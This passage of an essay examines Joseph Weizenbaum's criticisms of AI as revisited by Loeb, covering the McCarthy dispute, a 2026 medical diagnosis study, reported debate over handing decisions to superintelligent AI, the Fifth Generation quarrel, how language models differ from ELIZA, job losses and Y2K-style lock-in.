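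Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. On knowledge, he asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. He said the maxim meant that people need no priesthood to tell them what to do, the opposite of McCarthy's reading. He was angriest about the politics, and compared the label "new left" to "pinko" and "commie" in earlier decades.

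Weizenbaum was right to be angry, since a person's politics don't show that machine therapy is harmless. The lobotomy comparison is also a fair answer to anyone who thinks a cure settles the matter. But the comparison relies on identifying a harm, which is what McCarthy had asked for. The two men disagreed less about whether to consider harms than about whether damage to people's idea of themselves is one. McCarthy had the better argument about the maxim. People who are sure who and what they are have done terrible things, and Weizenbaum offered no way to tell them from the ones he admired.

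McCarthy had an interest in the outcome. When Physics Today chose him as its reviewer, the physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977) complained in *Book-review complaint* that this was "letting the wolf tend the sheep". But Lederberg made a related criticism more mildly. He thought Weizenbaum swung between belittling what AI could do, lamenting people's faith in it and fearing what would happen if it worked. Those positions can be consistent, but a reader has to know which one Weizenbaum is defending at any moment. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly because of his comments, while McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his.

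### A program that out-diagnoses physicians

A recent medical study, which isn't one of Loeb's examples, is a harder test of these arguments than anything available in 1976. Microsoft published it in Science on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI described it in "Building Medical Superintelligence". The study compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians.

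The argument from ability fails for the task in the study. Relabeling diagnosis as calculation would not save it, because a critic who relabels every task that way once a machine does it well can never be wrong, and so gives no useful warning.

A better reason to treat much of diagnosis as calculation is that each case in the study had a correct answer, since whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on anybody's values. Diagnosis looks like judgment because physicians rely on experience they can't fully turn into rules, but the study suggests that a machine can match their results without having that experience. Weizenbaum's contrast combines two separate questions, whether people can write down the rules for a task and whether the answer depends on what they value. In diagnosis, people mostly can't write down the rules, but the answer mostly doesn't depend on their values.

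The decisions around the diagnosis depend on values. Somebody has to decide whether a slightly more certain diagnosis is worth a painful test, or whether an 85-year-old should have an operation that might give her another year but might mean she spends it in hospital. These are judgments in Weizenbaum's sense, and a score for correct diagnoses doesn't measure them.

The argument from principle survives, partly because it may never have applied to diagnosis. Respect and understanding matter a great deal in how a doctor treats a patient, but identifying a rare disease is not an act of respect or understanding. Weizenbaum accepted that surgeons must keep a psychological distance while they operate, provided they still see the patient as a whole person somewhere in their "inner being". By the same reasoning, he could have accepted a doctor using a diagnostic machine, provided the doctor saw the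 patient that way. If he had extended the principle to diagnosis, he would have had to defend it to the patients whose diseases the physicians missed.

The study raises the most problems for Buchanan's test of responsibility. Suppose a physician and the system each diagnose the same hundred very hard cases and score as the two groups did. The physician can correct the system in at most the 17 cases it gets wrong. But the system is right in 47 more cases than the physician, so in at least 47 cases it is right and the physician is wrong. A physician who overrode it at every disagreement would do far more harm than good. One who never overrode it would resemble the doctors who Weizenbaum complained had become "mere conduits" between patients and drug companies. To stay responsible, a physician would need to know when the system tends to fail, and the hospital would have to answer for choosing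 the system and checking its results.

### Governing society and completing a task

Superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass people at almost everything, would be the hardest test of the argument from ability. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to such systems. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

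Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction resembles Weizenbaum's in one way. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, whereas governing includes choosing the destination. But Amodei's distinction, as Newsweek reported it, seems to depend on how much the AI controls, while Weizenbaum's depends on what kind of decision it makes. Treating a depressed patient is a task, so Amodei's distinction alone wouldn't rule out Colby's computer therapist. A state could also hand AI systems its decisions on parole, school places and hospital waiting lists,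 one task at a time, and end up with machines doing a good deal of its governing without anyone having voted for that.

The sentence on page 227 does little to rule out this handover, because someone who believes that a superintelligent system would be wise can accept the sentence and still favour the handover. An opponent would have to show that intelligence of that kind doesn't bring wisdom, or argue that people should govern themselves even if a machine would do it better. The second answer is the argument from principle on a much larger scale. It is more convincing for government than for therapy, because a patient may only want to get well, while citizens also want to be able to remove whoever is in charge.

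According to Axios, the employees believe that humanity will hand over power and that it often should. Weizenbaum's point about inevitability applies to the prediction that it will. The more certain people are that the handover is coming, the less they will feel they have to defend it.

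## What Loeb takes from Weizenbaum about ChatGPT and AI hype

Loeb ended his January 2023 essay, "Computers enable fantasies", with five questions that Weizenbaum had asked in 1978. They come from "Once more—A Computer Revolution", an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where Weizenbaum complained that people "almost never" ask such things about new developments in computing. Roughly Daily reproduces the essay's closing passage, in which Loeb says this was still true in 2023. Slightly shortened, the questions are:

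1. Who benefits from our much-advertised technological progress, and who are its victims?
2. What limits should people in general, and scientists and engineers in particular, put on the use of computation in human affairs?
3. What does the computer do to people's image of themselves and to human dignity, as well as to economies and the war potential of nations?
4. What irreversible forces does our worship of high technology set going?
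5. Can our children live with the world we are building?

Loeb offers these questions for debate and doesn't answer them. The passage names neither ChatGPT nor any other program, so readers have to work out what the questions imply about ChatGPT. Loeb's 2021 article helps somewhat by explaining the thinking behind them.

The wording is loaded, since a question about "victims" assumes that there are some, and "worship" is a disparaging word for enthusiasm. Weizenbaum had more or less made up his mind, but he acknowledged that computers could have benefits. In 1983 he wrote that the computer made possible, in principle, "a world of plenty for everyone", though he thought people were well on the way to using it to bring about the opposite.

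### The ideas behind the questions

Loeb thinks people rarely ask these questions because they are used to asking only questions a computer can answer. He quotes Weizenbaum's remark that the computer had almost always been "a solution looking for a problem", from *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper (ben-Aaron, 1985). Weizenbaum thought computer enthusiasts start with the tool, rather than with a problem as people usually do, and describe whatever they find as a job for it.

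He had already used the phrase in 1983, with American schools as his example. Pupils were reading, writing and reasoning poorly, and the main response was to sit them at computers before anyone had found out why they were doing badly. He thought they might become "computer literate" while remaining functionally illiterate in their own language.

In 1983 Weizenbaum, who had once helped to computerise banking, conceded that it might be good that people no longer had to sort bank checks by hand. But he objected that people bought the computer before they had looked at the problem, and that objection is fair even when the computer turns out to solve a real one.

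In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum also compared the habit of describing minds and societies as if they were computers to a lamppost "under whose light, and only under whose light", people look for answers to burning questions. The image recalls the old joke about the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. A school, for example, may count the minutes its pupils spend on reading software but never try to find out why they dislike reading, because that is much harder.

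In two sentences near the end of the article, Loeb writes that hype about AI "continues to overstate the capabilities of these systems" and that the myths around AI "distract from the humans doing the work". He supports these claims with other people's research, including, for the second, two books about the people who moderate what users post online. Loeb published the article in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so he wasn't judging ChatGPT. He also quotes Weizenbaum's view that the leading AI researchers overestimated their programs but were right about "the readiness of people to believe such things".

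### The quarrel over *The Fifth Generation*

Weizenbaum was able to apply these ideas in 1983, when Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, and McCorduck was a science writer. The book was about a ten-year plan by Japan's trade ministry and its big electronics firms to build computers that could, according to its jacket, "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and even understand speech and writing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to respond with a project on the scale of the moon landing. Loeb mentions the quarrel only in passing, as one that permanently damaged relations, but it is a useful earlier example of someone publicly disputing AI hype.

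Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that October. He opened with a quiz that quoted Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". He removed the reference to the computer and suggested that, with "national socialism" in its place, the passage could pass for Goebbels. The argument is poor because many harmless sentences turn sinister if you change the noun. The three continued the argument in the letters column in December, where Feigenbaum and McCorduck proposed substituting "reading and writing", which have also supported much wickedness, and Weizenbaum didn't answer that point.

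Weizenbaum was much better on the history of AI boasts. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that in the "visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This had not happened by 1983, when the Japanese were pursuing the same ambition. Weizenbaum called it as absurd as it had been 25 years earlier, and for a long time events supported him. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, the main theme of AI's history into the early 2000s was disappointment, apart from a brief industry in the 1980s selling expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge.

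But for much of the review Weizenbaum assumes that the machines will work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described a "geriatric robot" that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories. When he attacked the idea, they said he had missed an obvious "sendup". He replied that somebody could and would build one, and that it fitted the world in the rest of their book. He was right to take the idea more seriously than they did. A 2025 study cited in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion.

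The head of the Japanese project had promised that its computers would eliminate "distortions in values". Weizenbaum thought this was "a question of the willingness of populations to surrender themselves" to convenient devices, rather than of the computers' technical power, which he expected readers to wonder about. His view is close to Mumford's bribe, and to Loeb's point about how willing ELIZA's users were to be fooled.

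Weizenbaum also asked who stood to gain and who would have to pay. He answered that the military stood to gain. The book quotes a Pentagon official who would fund an American project if somebody could think of "a good defense application". It claims that there are other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum reported reading the remaining forty pages without finding one.

Some of the 1983 sales pitch came back with ChatGPT. *Ask Me Anything* (2026) examines company websites, posts by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage from November 2022 to August 2024. It identifies four recurring stories, in which chatbots are sources of knowledge, are eerie, are weapons in a battle between technology giants, or will bring either an apocalypse or something like salvation. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also described a battle, in which Japan was the rival and losing would mean the "wimpish end"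 of the American century. Presenting a technology as a race helps sell it, because people who question whether to compete seem to favour losing.

### How a language model differs from ELIZA

*The Limits of Computation* calls ELIZA "the precursor to all chatbots". That is true of the basic idea of holding a conversation with a program, but ChatGPT and ELIZA work in completely different ways.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules himself, keyword by keyword. Nobody writes the rules for a large language model's replies. Developers start with billions of adjustable numbers and an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the program uses those numbers to estimate how likely every word it knows is to come next:

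P(next word | all the words so far)

Training then changes the numbers slightly so that the word that came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of words (or, often, pieces of words). Afterwards, developers train the model further using people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. To reply to a user, the model chooses a next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

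ELIZA answered Weizenbaum's sentence "It seems that you hate me" by copying "hate" into its reply. A language model will reply differently to "hate" than to "admire" or to nonsense, because people use those words differently in the text it learned from. It can also use everything the user said earlier in the conversation, whereas ELIZA almost always used only the last line.

The same Smithsonian magazine article quotes Herbert Lin of Stanford, who thinks ELIZA resembles today's chatbots about as much as the Wright brothers' plane resembles a 747. If anything, this overstates the similarity, since those two planes fly on the same principles. *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* is more accurate in describing "a vast technological gap".

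The gap matters for Weizenbaum's remedy, which was to explain how a program worked. He thought this would make its magic crumble. A paragraph is enough to give the rules behind a particular ELIZA reply. A paragraph can also describe how a language model is trained, but it won't tell you why the model gave a particular answer. In 2008 Weizenbaum complained that no one could understand large programs any more because people had lost the history of how they were made. With language models the problem starts earlier, because nobody wrote the rules.

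AI systems can also do work that doesn't depend on anyone feeling understood. When the Microsoft system outscored physicians at diagnosis, its answers were right or wrong regardless of the impression it made on people. Mathematics is a clearer example, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable form.

The Lean version is important because it removes the ELIZA effect from the assessment. A computer has checked the argument, so it doesn't matter whether anyone feels that the model understands waves. Weizenbaum's test of understanding in 1967 was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, and he required only enough understanding to serve some purpose. By that standard, the models understand this part of mathematics.

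Mathematics is also a problem for one of Weizenbaum's arguments from 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that the burden of producing the world's future knowledge would pass "from human heads to machine artifacts". Weizenbaum answered that computers don't even produce information, but only transform it and usually lose some of it. When a computer adds 2 and 5 to get 7, for example, nobody can recover the 2 and the 5 from the 7. But a proof also only draws out what its assumptions already imply, so by this argument no human mathematician has ever produced information either. Yet mathematicians plainly know something after proving a theorem that they didn't know before. Feigenbaum and McCorduck may have been far too early, but their claim wasn't nonsense.

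### Which of the criticisms need weak machines

Loeb's charge that hype overstates what AI can do is true only if the machines are weaker than advertised. That was easy to support in 2021. Anyone who repeats the charge now has to name a particular claim and show that it is false, because general suspicion about what the machines can do has become a bad guide. Some claims will still be false. For example, a company whose model does well at mathematics may suggest that it can also run a school, which skill at mathematics doesn't show. The amount of excitement is also a poor guide. Even if the peak of the chatbot hype has passed, as *Ask Me Anything* suggests, the programs can go on improving.

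Loeb also quotes Weizenbaum's line "Real life is not computable" as a neat summary of his outlook. The line could be a forecast that programs will fail at most of what people do, which looks less plausible every year. It could also mean that living a life isn't a matter of getting results, in which case nothing a program achieves counts against it. The two readings differ much as Weizenbaum's arguments from ability and from principle do, and a reader has to decide which reading Loeb is endorsing.

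The point about solutions in search of problems still holds, and capable machines probably make it more pressing, since a manager has better reasons to buy one and try it on everything. But it doesn't fit every use of AI. Doctors, for example, were struggling to identify rare diseases long before anyone built a computer.

Something similar is true of the lamppost. A stronger lamp lights more ground, and people will find real answers there. Mathematics is among the best-lit ground, because a proof is either right or wrong. The danger is that the more people find under the lamp, the less reason they will have to look anywhere else, which would not have happened to the same extent with a weak machine.

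The charge that AI relies on hidden workers can also apply to capable systems, but progress could weaken it. Language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and developers pay people to rate answers. Developers need fewer raters where a computer can check the answers, as it can with some mathematical proofs. Somebody therefore has to check the charge for each system, because it depends on how the company built it.

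None of the five questions depends on what the machines can't do, and the third gets harder as they improve. Weizenbaum worried that people would come to think of themselves as machines. He didn't consider that people might think less of themselves because a machine was better at their work, as a mathematician might if a model settled a conjecture he had spent ten years on.

### Call centres and the question of who benefits

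Call centres are a good test of the first question, though Loeb doesn't use this example. In his 1983 review, Weizenbaum complained about synthesized voices that told telephone callers what to do next and thanked them for doing it. He also asked how society would provide for people who had lost their work to machines.

Suppose a company employs 100 people at a call centre in a rich country. It gives 40 of the jobs to a chatbot and moves the other 60 to a lower-wage country. The second country would gain 60 jobs, while the number of call centre workers worldwide would fall by 40. Both figures would be correct, so someone who wanted to praise or condemn the chatbot could pick whichever suited them.

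Neither count would cover what happened to the 100 people who lost their jobs. If most of them found other office work at lower pay, unemployment would hardly rise, though they would be among Weizenbaum's victims. The chatbot would have caused only 40 of the losses, unless the company moved the other jobs because the chatbot had left the centre too small to keep open.

The company would spend less on wages, and the people it hired abroad would gain jobs. If the chatbots are good, callers benefit too, though some workers still lose their jobs. But a company that believes false hype may cut its staff even if the chatbots are bad, which hurts callers as well as workers.

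### What becomes hard to undo

Loeb has since written about something close to the fourth question, without mentioning Weizenbaum or chatbots. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) compares AI with Y2K and traces the date problem to two technical standards from around 1970 that let programmers write the year with two digits. Both standards came with qualifications, and one allowed four-digit years when the data covered more than one century. In 1971 the programmer Robert Bemer warned that two-digit years called for "extreme caution". The concern only caught on in the last few years of the century, when computers were already running in the background of electricity supply, telephones and banking.

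Loeb fears that something similar is happening with AI. Companies are building it into finance, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry in the name of efficiency, so even people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it. This argument is stronger if the machines are capable, since companies have more reason to rely on a program that usually works.

Y2K is an awkward example of an irreversible force, however, because people reversed it, and Loeb himself calls it a challenge that was "successfully met". It shows that a cheap decision can become very expensive to undo once enough other systems depend on it. The Y2K repairers also had the advantage of knowing what the fault was and exactly when it would occur, whereas nobody knows when AI in the banking system might fail.

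The 2026 essay also complicates Loeb's claim that people almost never ask Weizenbaum's questions. He opens it by noting how often technology executives and financiers talk openly about AI wiping out humanity, which is a drastic form of the question about our children. He now worries that such talk may distract people from duller dangers, though he puts this as a question and gives no evidence that it happens, and people can worry about two things at once. But he is right that somebody needs to ask the duller questions, and he gives a good example when he asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years.
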